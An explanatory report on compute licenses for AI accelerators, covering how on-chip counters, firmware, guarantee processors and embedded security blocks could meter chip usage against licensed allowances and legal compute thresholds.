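# On-chip operation counters and tamper-resistant usage metering for AI compute licenses

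## What a compute license is and how the idea developed

A compute license is a digitally signed message that permits one named AI chip to do a stated amount of work. The chip counts its work against the license. When the amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies another. Researchers have proposed such licenses since early 2024, mostly as a way for governments to control who can use the most powerful AI chips and how much they can use them. The idea is still largely untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated on-chip metering as technically plausible but in need of research and development.

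*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a chip operates under a license. When the chip powers up, it searches its memory for an unused license. In Petrie's example, the license covers 10^15 clock cycles (a clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal timing signal). The chip checks that the license names this particular device and carries a genuine signature, records the license as used, and adds 10^15 cycles to its allowance, the amount of licensed work it has left. It then runs normally while a meter subtracts the cycles it uses. At two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current data-center chip, 10^15 cycles last a little under six days. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting more and computes nothing until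 one arrives.

The owner can send the request by any convenient means to the authorizer, the body whose signing key makes a license valid. Petrie suggests email as the simplest option. The chip needs no live connection, so the scheme is usually called offline licensing.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an unlicensed chip could run at reduced capacity or lose only one ability, such as moving data to memory, rather than shut down completely. It also explains that a chip license is separate from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. Licenses that a chip reads have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock functions of chips they already have.

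### Some basic terms

These chips are accelerators, processors built for the large matrix calculations of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Their speed is usually given in operations per second. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, and a FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals). An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOPs a second at the precision common in AI work.

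A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. Developers run it on many accelerators for weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which would take ten H100s about a year at full speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about twelve days to perform that many operations at full speed, and longer in practice because no cluster keeps every chip busy all the time.

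A single license is tiny compared with these figures. A run of 10^26 operations would use around 200,000 licenses of the size in Petrie's example. An authorizer that wants to influence such a run therefore has to control a very large number of small permissions, each checked by a different chip.

The check relies on ordinary computer security tools, including firmware (low-level code that runs on the chip or its board) and digital signatures. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but cannot produce one. A chip that checks licenses this way stores only the public key, so someone who takes it apart won't find the key needed to forge a license.

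Manufacturers normally sign their firmware too. With secure boot, the chip checks that signature each time it starts and does not start if someone has altered the code. An owner might still load an older signed version that lacks the license check, so chips also need rollback protection, which blocks earlier versions. Petrie points out that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both protections, which is a large part of why he thought licensing could come quickly.

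An attestation is a report on a chip's identity and state that the chip signs with its own secret key and sends out, whereas a license is sent to the chip. An authorizer could use an attestation to confirm that a chip runs the right firmware, or that it has used up its earlier licenses and its owner is not stockpiling them.

### How the proposals developed

Most of this work builds on a proposal by Shavit that did not involve licenses. Firmware on each accelerator would save, at random moments, a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory (weights are the numbers that training adjusts). Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to account for every fingerprint with records of the training run that produced it. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million such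 chips, 232 inspectors could catch training runs of around 10^25 operations, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These measures record computation but don't block it. Shavit assumes a developer will break the rules only if it can still look compliant, in which case the threat of discovery may well be enough to deter it. That threat won't stop a developer that doesn't mind being caught once the model exists.

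The idea of blocking chips that lack a license came in January 2024 with *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed a hardened security module on every high-end data-center chip, which would block the chip unless it had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date "operating license" from the manufacturer or a regulator. They argued that much of the technology already exists, since iPhones reject unauthorized apps and Google remotely checks the chips in its data centers. But they cautioned that companies generally did not design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimated that closing that gap would take 18 months to four years.

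Ten days later RAND, an American research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page paper by Kulp and six colleagues. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes an analysis centered on export controls. The analysis covers which policy goals chip mechanisms could serve, how attackers might compromise the mechanisms, and what might protect them. The paper's lasting contribution to licensing is probably its division of the system into parts. As O'Gara and colleagues relay it, any licensing scheme needs licenses, meters, and "throttling actions" that limit the chip when no valid license is present. According to Ansari, Kulp and colleagues also observed that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, and that added logic could cap them at a value set by a license.

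In April 2024 Petrie proposed a firmware update as the simplest version of the idea that could work soon. It could reach chips already sold as well as new ones. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and deployment a year at best, with a more secure hardware version using the same license format to follow in two to four years. The firmware version would be faster to deploy but would offer only weak protection against physical attack. Petrie accepted this because such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

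Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, were a much more ambitious proposal. David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from August 2024, developed it. The design puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which observes the accelerator and enforces agreed rules on its use. Licensing is one of many possible rules, and the processor might require a license only for computations in a certain size range. The parties to an agreement could also change the rules later without replacing hardware.

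That flexibility worries people because whoever can change the rules can tighten them. Under the interim report's proposal, chips stop working unless they receive a firmware update about every three months, which in practice makes each update a sort of license. As a safeguard, Petrie and colleagues suggested that every chip could keep the option of returning to a permanently approved minimal set of rules, such as a cap on the number of connected chips. The same four people expanded the proposal in April 2025 in a series for ARIA, a British government research funder. The series opens with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). By then they conceded that early versions might have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be.

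The most recent design moves the license check into the chip's own circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each block checks licenses independently and withholds one necessary function without a valid one. An attacker, who normally needs to find only one weakness, would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100.

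These proposals come from a small group of people. Petrie contributed to the firmware, flexHEG and off-switch proposals, Aarne contributed to the CNAS report and flexHEG, and Kulp and Petrie both co-wrote O'Gara's overview. Their agreement that licensing is feasible is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from several independent groups would be. They are, however, fairly open about what nobody has built.

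### What the licenses are meant to achieve

The purpose closest to current policy is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. A stolen chip would use up its allowance and stop. Smuggling is harder to prevent because the chip does not detect it. Petrie argues in the firmware paper that a smuggler would have to file false license applications. The smuggler would have to keep filing them for the chips to keep working, but the authorizer would still need good ownership records, and probably some inspections, to spot the false applications. If an inspector finds chips missing, the authorizer can stop issuing licenses for them. It could also withhold licenses more widely if a new AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities.

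The mechanism would appeal to chipmakers because a government that trusts it may allow sales it would otherwise forbid. In a December follow-up, CNAS (2024) recommended that the US Department of Commerce define a set of security features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues, however, think a government might need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, and that chip mechanisms could more plausibly keep controls from spreading to further countries.

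International agreements are the second major use, and the main one for flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that its most distinctive advantages lie there. States in a technological race hesitate to restrain themselves without assurance that their rivals are doing the same, and ordinary inspections could expose the technical secrets at stake. A trusted third party could inspect everyone and report only who had complied, but the major powers are unlikely to agree on one. Petrie and colleagues want the chip to fill that role. It could support a statement such as "this model used less than a given number of operations" without revealing the exact figure. According to a companion memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), governments need assurance that no credible effort to break the rules could succeed.

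Another idea is that several parties should have to approve a very large training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses digital votes and vetoes over risky runs, but treats the idea as speculative. Signatures make the voting fairly easy to implement. In the flexHEG interim report, chips accept a rule change only when a set number of the authorized parties have signed it, and the 2025 overview describes several states approving large runs. Petrie's firmware paper also suggests having, say, two thirds of approved regulators sign each license, but its purpose is to protect against a leaked key rather than to share power, though one mechanism could do both.

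A license in the firmware design specifies a chip and a number of cycles, but not the training run the chip will join. Even if ten governments signed it, they would have approved only chip time, and an owner with enough licensed chips could start a huge run without another vote. Requiring a license for computations above a size threshold comes closer to the stated aim, provided the guarantee processors can determine the total size of a computation spread over many chips.

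### Metering, licensing and location checks

The literature often conflates metering, licensing and location checks. Metering records how much work a chip has done. Licensing permits work, and blocks it when permission is missing. A location check establishes roughly where the chip is. CNAS makes part of this distinction by separating "verification" from "operating licenses", but Ansari classifies Petrie's off-switches as monitoring even though they block work.

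A meter is useful without a license. The chip could sign a usage report, and a regulator or treaty partner could decide how to respond, which is all some agreements would require. A license can also work without a meter if it expires on a given date, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

Location checks, unlike licenses, estimate where a chip is. In the approach that O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its response with its own secret key, and the delay gives an estimate of its distance from each server. This requires a connection, which some secure data centers deliberately lack, whereas an owner can carry a license to an isolated chip by hand. Location checks also don't reveal what a chip is training. Because a licensed chip could be moved across a border and keep working until its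 allowance runs out, an authorizer could combine the two methods by renewing licenses only for chips that pass a location check.

Unlike location checks, licensing by amount of work, as in Petrie's designs, depends on accurate metering. If the meter misses half the cycles, a license for 10^15 cycles permits twice that many, even if the license's signature is valid and the authorizer's key is secure.

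## Choosing the unit the chip counts

Petrie's sample license is for 10^15 clock cycles, but the laws on large training runs set limits in arithmetic operations. The two counts can differ widely, because a chip may do hundreds of thousands of operations in one cycle and none in the next. A meter could also count hours of use, or the data a chip moves to its memory and to other chips. For licensing, the important factor is probably the maximum useful work an owner can get from each counted unit.

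### Clock cycles and chip-hours

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles. Cycles are the closest measure of how long someone has used a chip, and rules based on time are simple to write. The design only has to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't need a more detailed measure. Every AI chip can keep track of its cycles. And chips probably contain several clocks, which the firmware could compare with each other to detect tampering.

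None of Petrie's reasons for counting cycles is that they measure training well. O'Gara and colleagues go further than Petrie in their summary of the design, calling cycles an effective proxy for the operations used in training neural networks. A cycle counter records the same number whether the chip is multiplying matrices or waiting for data, as long as the clock keeps running.

Counting cycles is useful to an authorizer because the hardware limits how much work a chip can do per cycle. An owner can get more work from a license by keeping the chip busier, but only up to that limit.

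A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and Ansari rates those records as usable for monitoring today. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Chip-hours are easier to explain than cycles, but they don't account for changes in clock speed. An owner who runs a chip 10% faster gets 10% more cycles out of an hour-based license but would use up a cycle-based license sooner. Neither unit represents the same amount of work on every chip, because newer models do far more work per hour and usually more per cycle. An authorizer would need a separate conversion rate for each model.

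### What counts as one operation

The chip could instead count arithmetic operations, but "one operation" has several meanings. Most AI work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which a chip does in a single step called a multiply-add. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) follows the usual convention and counts each multiply-add as two operations, whatever number format the chip uses.

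A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. The format fp32 uses 32 bits, fp16 and bf16 use 16, and int8 stores whole numbers in 8. Fewer bits give less precision, but they let the chip do more operations at once. Kimpson and colleagues list these peak rates for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100:

| Number format | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 19.5 trillion |
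| tf32 (a less precise variant of fp32) | 156 trillion |
| fp16 or bf16 | 312 trillion |
| int8 | 624 trillion |

The fp32 figure is for the chip's general-purpose cores, and the others are for its tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. The same chip can therefore do 32 times as many operations per second in one format as in another.

An inspector who assumes the wrong number format can be badly misled. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of an operator whose declared fp16 work takes up half of a given period. In the other half, the chips could do as many hidden int8 operations as they could have done fp16 operations in the whole period.

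The fastest format in the table, int8, is an integer format, so a meter that counted only FLOPs would miss it. Developers use int8 mainly to run finished models, but it can also matter for training, which often includes having a model generate text for itself or another model to learn from. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer circuits as separate things to meter.

To account for different number formats, the meter could weight each operation by its number of bits. US export controls already rate chips in a similar way. On the A100, 312 trillion 16-bit operations would then count the same as 624 trillion 8-bit operations, so switching between them would not change how fast a busy chip uses up its license. But the weights are a guess about how useful each operation is. If a developer learned to train equally well with 8-bit numbers, it could do twice the training on the same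 allowance. The meter would also have to record the format of every operation it counts.

Even in a single number format, the number of operations a chip executes can differ from the number the model needs. Kimpson and colleagues call the first "hardware operations" and the second "model FLOPs". An A100 can skip half the multiplications in a calculation if the model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, which makes the hardware count lower than a simple estimate from the model's size.

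Repeated work, by contrast, inflates the count. During training, data passes forward through the model, and a backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic without training the model any further.

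A meter on the chip counts only hardware operations. An owner whose license limits operations could get more use out of it by buying more memory to avoid repeated work, which would cut the count by up to a quarter. That gain is fairly modest, and arithmetic on circuits the meter doesn't cover would be a much bigger problem.

### Memory and network traffic

A meter could instead count bytes. According to O'Gara and colleagues, memory traffic tracks the movement of weights, activations and training data. Traffic on the fast links between chips, such as Nvidia's NVLink, is a sign that many chips are training or running a model together. Traffic over PCIe, which connects a chip to its host computer, also includes saved copies of a model.

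These counts could help show what kind of job a chip is doing, but they are poor measures of how much work it does. Suppose a chip reads one 16-bit (two-byte) weight and applies it to a single token (a word or part of a word). That is one multiply-add, or two operations for two bytes. If the chip processes 1,000 tokens together, it can read the weight once and apply it 1,000 times, doing 2,000 operations for the same two bytes.

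Large training runs already process many tokens together, so developers have less to gain from adding more. They could still reduce memory traffic by using smaller number formats or by recalculating activations instead of storing them. They could also reduce network traffic by compressing the updates that chips exchange or sending them less often. With any of these changes, a run would use less of a license measured in bytes, even though the developer might end up with much the same model.

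### How the law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all operations equally, regardless of floating-point precision. The annex on counting doesn't address integer arithmetic.

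Developers can estimate the total in two ways. The hardware-based method is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak rate in operations per second, and U is their utilization, the share of that peak they achieved. For many language models, developers can instead use

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and D is the number of tokens used in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Either way, the Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%. *Training compute thresholds*, an external study on the AI Act, discusses the difficulty of making such estimates for complex model designs and the need for standard methods.

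Whether computation counts toward the total depends on why the chips did the work. If a developer privately generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The total also excludes testing a finished model, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and recalculating activations to save memory. A chip would record the same kind of arithmetic in all these cases. Its count could provide evidence for or against a developer's report, but someone would still have to decide which work counts.

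A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps identify which models are general-purpose. A relative threshold applies to companies that modify another developer's model. They normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. To apply that test, a regulator would need to know how much compute was used to train the original model, as well as the count from the company's own chips.

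According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to issue fines under these rules began on August 2, 2026.

The 10^25 figure may also change. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

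The US reporting rule, revoked in January 2025, set its 10^26 limit in "integer or floating-point operations". That wording avoided the int8 gap, but it also counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Ansari points out that both the EU and US rules relied on developers' self-reported figures.

### How much work one license allows

The license in Petrie's example shows how much these choices matter. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second takes about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, to use up 10^15 cycles. If it does 10^15 operations a second throughout, roughly the 16-bit peak of an H100, it completes about 5.9 × 10^20 operations, or around 590,000 per cycle. Slowing the clock would make the license last longer but would not change this total, because the chip would still do the same number of operations per cycle.

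Real chips run well below their peak speed. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its sample calculations, which would halve the work done under the license. The number format can make a larger difference. The table below assumes that this chip's formats differ in speed by the same ratios as the A100's.

| Number format | Operations at full utilization | Operations at 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
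| fp32 | 3.7 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| tf32 | 2.9 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| fp16 or bf16 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 2.9 × 10^20 |
| int8 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 5.9 × 10^20 |

For the same license, the largest figure is 64 times the smallest. Much of that range is irrelevant in practice, because nobody would choose to train a large model in the slowest format. The fourfold difference between 16-bit work at half utilization and int8 work at full speed is a more realistic concern.

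An authorizer that wants to be sure a developer stays below 10^25 operations has to assume the fastest format and full utilization, so it can issue only about 8,500 licenses. A developer doing ordinary 16-bit training at 50% utilization would run out of licenses at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the limit. If the authorizer issued 34,000 licenses so that this developer could reach the limit, a developer using int8 at full utilization could perform 4 × 10^25 operations.

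This margin hardly matters for disabling stolen or smuggled chips, since a thief who gets four times as much work out of the last license still exhausts it within a week. It matters a lot for a treaty or law that sets a numerical limit. Counting cycles alone therefore works well for the export controls Petrie had in mind, but it is a weak way to enforce a compute threshold.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several quantities at once, partly to make tampering harder and partly because the key inputs to AI development may change. A chip that counted operations in each format as well as cycles would remove most of the guesswork about format and utilization. Comparing the two counts could also reveal errors. In this example, 10^15 cycles can't contain more than about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, so a higher operation count would mean that at least one counter was wrong.

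## Where the counter sits in the chip

A counter's location largely determines who can falsify it. Researchers have proposed four places for a license meter: the chip's existing performance counters, firmware on a small processor inside the chip, a separate guarantee processor, and thousands of security blocks spread through the circuitry. These options overlap because firmware or a guarantee processor would often get its counts from the performance counters.

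### Existing performance counters

A performance counter is a small piece of memory inside a chip that holds a count of a particular event. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) documents a simple one for accelerators built on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. It counts the clock cycles during which the accelerator has a job. It has 64 bits, enough to count for about 290 years at two billion cycles a second, and software can read it but not write to it. Software reads the number in two halves at slightly different moments, so Intel advises against reading it while the accelerator is working. A license meter would need a counter that software can read reliably during the work, because that is when it has to check its count.

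NVIDIA's data-center chips have a larger set of counters, and the most useful one for AI work is tensor activity. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines this as the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active, averaged over the chip and over a time interval. A reading of 20% could mean a fifth of the cores were busy for the whole interval, or all of them were busy for a fifth of it.

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, turned this reading into an estimate of how much arithmetic a chip does. They work at Nvidia and wanted to find wasted capacity in large clusters. Their formula is

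U = A × f / f_max

where U is the share of the chip's peak speed that it achieves, A is tensor activity, f is the current clock speed and f_max is the tensor cores' top clock speed. Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in 60% of cycles while the clock runs at 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz. The chip is then running at about 44% of its peak. For 16-bit formats that peak is

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

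where 132 is the number of core groups on the chip and 4,096 is the number of operations each group can do per cycle. The estimate comes to roughly 440 trillion operations per second.

A meter inside the chip wouldn't need the clock speed, because it could count active cycles and multiply them by 132 × 4,096, or about 541,000 operations per cycle. The number format is a harder problem, because tensor activity looks the same whether the chip is doing 16-bit operations or twice as many 8-bit ones. This suits Pedersen and colleagues, who wanted one measure of efficiency for every format, but a meter enforcing a license's limit on operations would also have to record the format. Nvidia's developer tool Nsight Compute can count operations in each format separately, so the hardware evidently supports it. However, developers use such tools on one program at a time, and the tools slow that program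 down.

#### How accurate the estimate is

Pedersen and colleagues tested the formula on matrix multiplications, where they knew exactly how much arithmetic each job required. They ran 500 randomly sized multiplications for five minutes apiece on each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The GB200 in their results is a newer Nvidia product.

| Chip and format | Average error (percentage points of peak) | Average error after correcting for padding |
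|---|---|---|
| H100, fp16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, tf32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, fp8 (8-bit) | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, fp16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, tf32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, fp8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The uncorrected estimates were usually too high, mainly because of padding. The chip divides a large matrix into fixed-size tiles and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which it multiplies like any other numbers. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, this added 2–3% to the arithmetic on average, or around 5% when the dimensions were not multiples of 128. The researchers measured the padding in a separate run and corrected for it.

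The corrected figures are probably the better guide for licensing. Multiplying zeros is useless to the developer, but the chip still does it, so a meter of hardware operations should include it. By that standard, the counters were accurate to within about one percentage point of peak. An error of one point still matters on a mostly idle chip, because it is 4% of the count when the chip runs at 25% of its peak.

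Irregular clock readings had very little effect on the estimate. Tensor activity is an average, but the software reads the clock speed at single moments, and on one H100 the speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during a steady job. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, reading the clock every 30 seconds instead of every second changed the estimate by less than a quarter of a point.

The results from real training are harder to interpret. The team compared the counters with the utilization that training software reported for 608 jobs at Nvidia, each using between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The correlation was only 0.53. The paper's abstract gives 0.78, but that excludes 82 jobs in which the team traced the disagreement to errors in the software's formula. In about one in six of the remaining jobs, the two figures still differed by more than ten percentage points.

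The software was sometimes wrong. For one model it reported 54% utilization while the counters gave 26%, because its formula counted about three times as much arithmetic as the model did. Correcting the formula lowered the figure to 18%. In another run the software left out recalculated activations and reported 26% against the counters' 34%. Including them raised its figure to 33%. Because of these errors, the comparison can't establish how accurate the counters are, and the matrix tests are better evidence. But it does suggest that a regulator would often learn more from counters than from the figures developers calculate themselves.

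Agreement was much better in a month-long run on 6,144 GB200 chips, where the two measures differed by less than one point on average.

Tensor activity also excludes work done on the chip's general-purpose cores. Pedersen and colleagues consider this omission negligible because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models. A developer could hide work by moving it to the general-purpose cores, but on an H100 they do only 256 32-bit operations per cycle in each core group, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate. A meter could also include the separate activity counters that Nvidia's chips have for these cores.

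#### Who can change the readings

Nobody was trying to cheat in any of these tests. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, and on a privately owned machine the owner is the administrator. According to NVIDIA, an administrator can also pause collection for the whole machine, which leaves blank values in the record. A gap doesn't prove cheating, because developers' tools need the same counters and an administrator may pause collection to use them. NVIDIA also offers a service for monitoring large numbers of chips, but its *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent that collects the data on the customer's own machines.

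Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counts, and that the H100 has no sealed log to preserve them. They therefore abandoned the counters and tried to infer a chip's activity from how quickly it solves set problems.

Ansari judged in April 2026 that repurposed counters are the weakest of the on-chip metering designs against an adversary, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. They are also the cheapest, since the circuits already exist. Ansari recommends them for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. That seems reasonable, provided the regulator has another way to catch a provider that stops cooperating.

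### Firmware on the chip's management processor

A firmware meter would read the counters inside the chip, so the figures would not have to pass through the owner's operating system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia GPUs such as the H100 reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors each. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host computer and has access to everything on the chip. Without any new hardware, firmware there could read a counter, subtract the result from the allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out.

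Petrie's design takes clock cycles as input and outputs the remaining allowance. Firmware could count operations instead, but only as accurately as the performance counters allow.

An attacker could defeat this meter without forging a license. Petrie's examples include interfering with the wires that carry the signal, running the chip in a way that avoids the comparison between usage and allowance, and disabling the halt. He suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree. A mismatch would need a real penalty, such as the loss of the rest of the current license. He would also tie the comparison to something the chip has to do often and can't easily skip. He offers no particular defense for the halt, because the right one depends on how the chipmaker builds it.

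The meter also has to keep an accurate count through restarts. According to Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2025), an unlicensed copy of Intel's accelerator design for FPGAs stops after 10,000 inferences (single uses of a trained AI model), a limit Intel later raised to 100,000. The owner can then reset the count by reprogramming the chip. A resettable limit is fine for a free trial but would make a compute license worthless. In Petrie's basic design, by contrast, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its license.

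Firmware makes the meter less dependent on the owner, but it still depends on the manufacturer, which holds the key that signs the firmware. A dishonest employee, or anyone who stole that key, could produce a version that undercounts. Outsiders would struggle to notice because both the code and the chip are usually proprietary. Petrie wants independent auditors to review the firmware, since a chipmaker may put low costs and satisfied customers first.

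Rohlf (2024), who doubts that chip-based controls would be easy to secure, argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips attacked. Firmware can fail this test. If every chip runs the same code, an attacker who finds a bug that lets them run other code can use it on all the chips. The manufacturer could issue a fix, but owners who want to evade the meter have no reason to install it. Physical attacks on the startup check are also possible, though an attacker would have to repeat them on each chip.

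The main advantage of firmware is that it can be developed quickly. Petrie estimates that a fairly robust version would take about six months. He compares it to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, and expects licensing to be simpler because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

### A separate guarantee processor

A guarantee processor moves the meter out of the chipmaker's proprietary code and into a small device that others can inspect. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected devices. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority if they disagree. Neither would be practical for a whole accelerator, which is far more complex and full of trade secrets.

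The processor could take in data such as performance counts, power use, network traffic, the contents of the accelerator's memory and the instructions it receives. How far anyone can trust these data depends on how the processor is connected. A plug-in card could read the accelerator's memory, but the data would travel through other components on the way, where a skilled attacker might substitute false data. A replacement for the server's management module would be easy to install and would already have power readings, but it would sit away from the main flow of data, which also makes false readings easier to supply.

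#### The interlock

The interlock version puts the guarantee processor on the only route into and out of the accelerator. In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), instructions pass through the processor before the accelerator can load them. The owner can't show the processor one set of data and give the accelerator another, because both receive the same stream. The processor could also block the stream if the owner breaks a rule or has no valid license.

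An interlock is very good at recording the data that enters and leaves the accelerator, but the amount of data is a poor measure of how many operations the accelerator performs. The guarantee processor would therefore still have to read the performance counters, measure power, or work out the number of operations from the instructions. If it reads the counters, it depends on the accelerator's internal circuits again, which weakens one of the main arguments for an interlock, that it can treat the accelerator as a black box.

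Counting operations from the instructions looks promising for standard programs. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations, plus padding. For one important family of Nvidia's matrix programs, Pedersen and colleagues could predict to within 1,000 how many operations the chip would execute, using only the matrix sizes and the settings encoded in the program's name. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, so an error of 1,000 would be less than one part in a billion.

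They couldn't do the same for two other families without information from the running chip. An owner trying to evade the meter could also write new programs or give a program a misleading name, so the guarantee processor would have to analyze the code itself. Its count would be right only if the accelerator carries out the instructions as given. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor could repeat some of the work as a check. They estimate that checking one of the 192 core groups on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100, would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

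The computing power an interlock needs depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power encrypting all the traffic would take at each of three points, assuming about 75 operations per byte.

| Traffic the interlock handles | Data rate | Computing power for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB per second | about 11% |
| Between nearby chips over NVLink | 900 GB per second | about 3% |
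| Over PCIe, toward the wider network | 128 GB per second | about 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits might do better. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1–2%, or around 5% if regulations required it.

The network card is the cheapest place for the counter, but a counter there reveals the least, because a chip can compute for a long time on data already in its memory without sending much to the network. Petrie and Aarne still like the idea of modifying the card, since data-center operators can replace it without a redesign of the accelerator. But the largest cloud companies have their own network hardware and encryption, which would be expensive to replace.

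Ansari considers the enclosed guarantee processor easier to protect physically than security blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also leaves open how much performance would drop if all the accelerator's traffic passed through the processor. The encryption estimates answer only part of that question because they don't measure delays in a working system. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures power from outside the accelerator, so it doesn't test an interlock either.

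### Thousands of security blocks

In Petrie's security-block design, the circuits that do the chip's work also count operations. Each block has a small but necessary job, such as performing certain additions or sending data left or right according to the first bit of its address. The block's allowance of operations is zero when the chip powers on. A valid license, tied to that block by a nonce, increases the allowance, and each operation the block performs reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

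This produces thousands of separate counts but no total. Blocks count different things, such as pieces of data routed or additions performed. Different programs use different parts of the chip, so some blocks would use up their allowances sooner than others, and the authorizer would have to set every allowance high enough for legitimate work. Petrie doesn't provide a way to convert a limit such as 10^25 operations into allowances for individual blocks. The design is therefore an off-switch with a rough usage limit, though Petrie suggests that later versions could produce a signed record of the work each block allowed.

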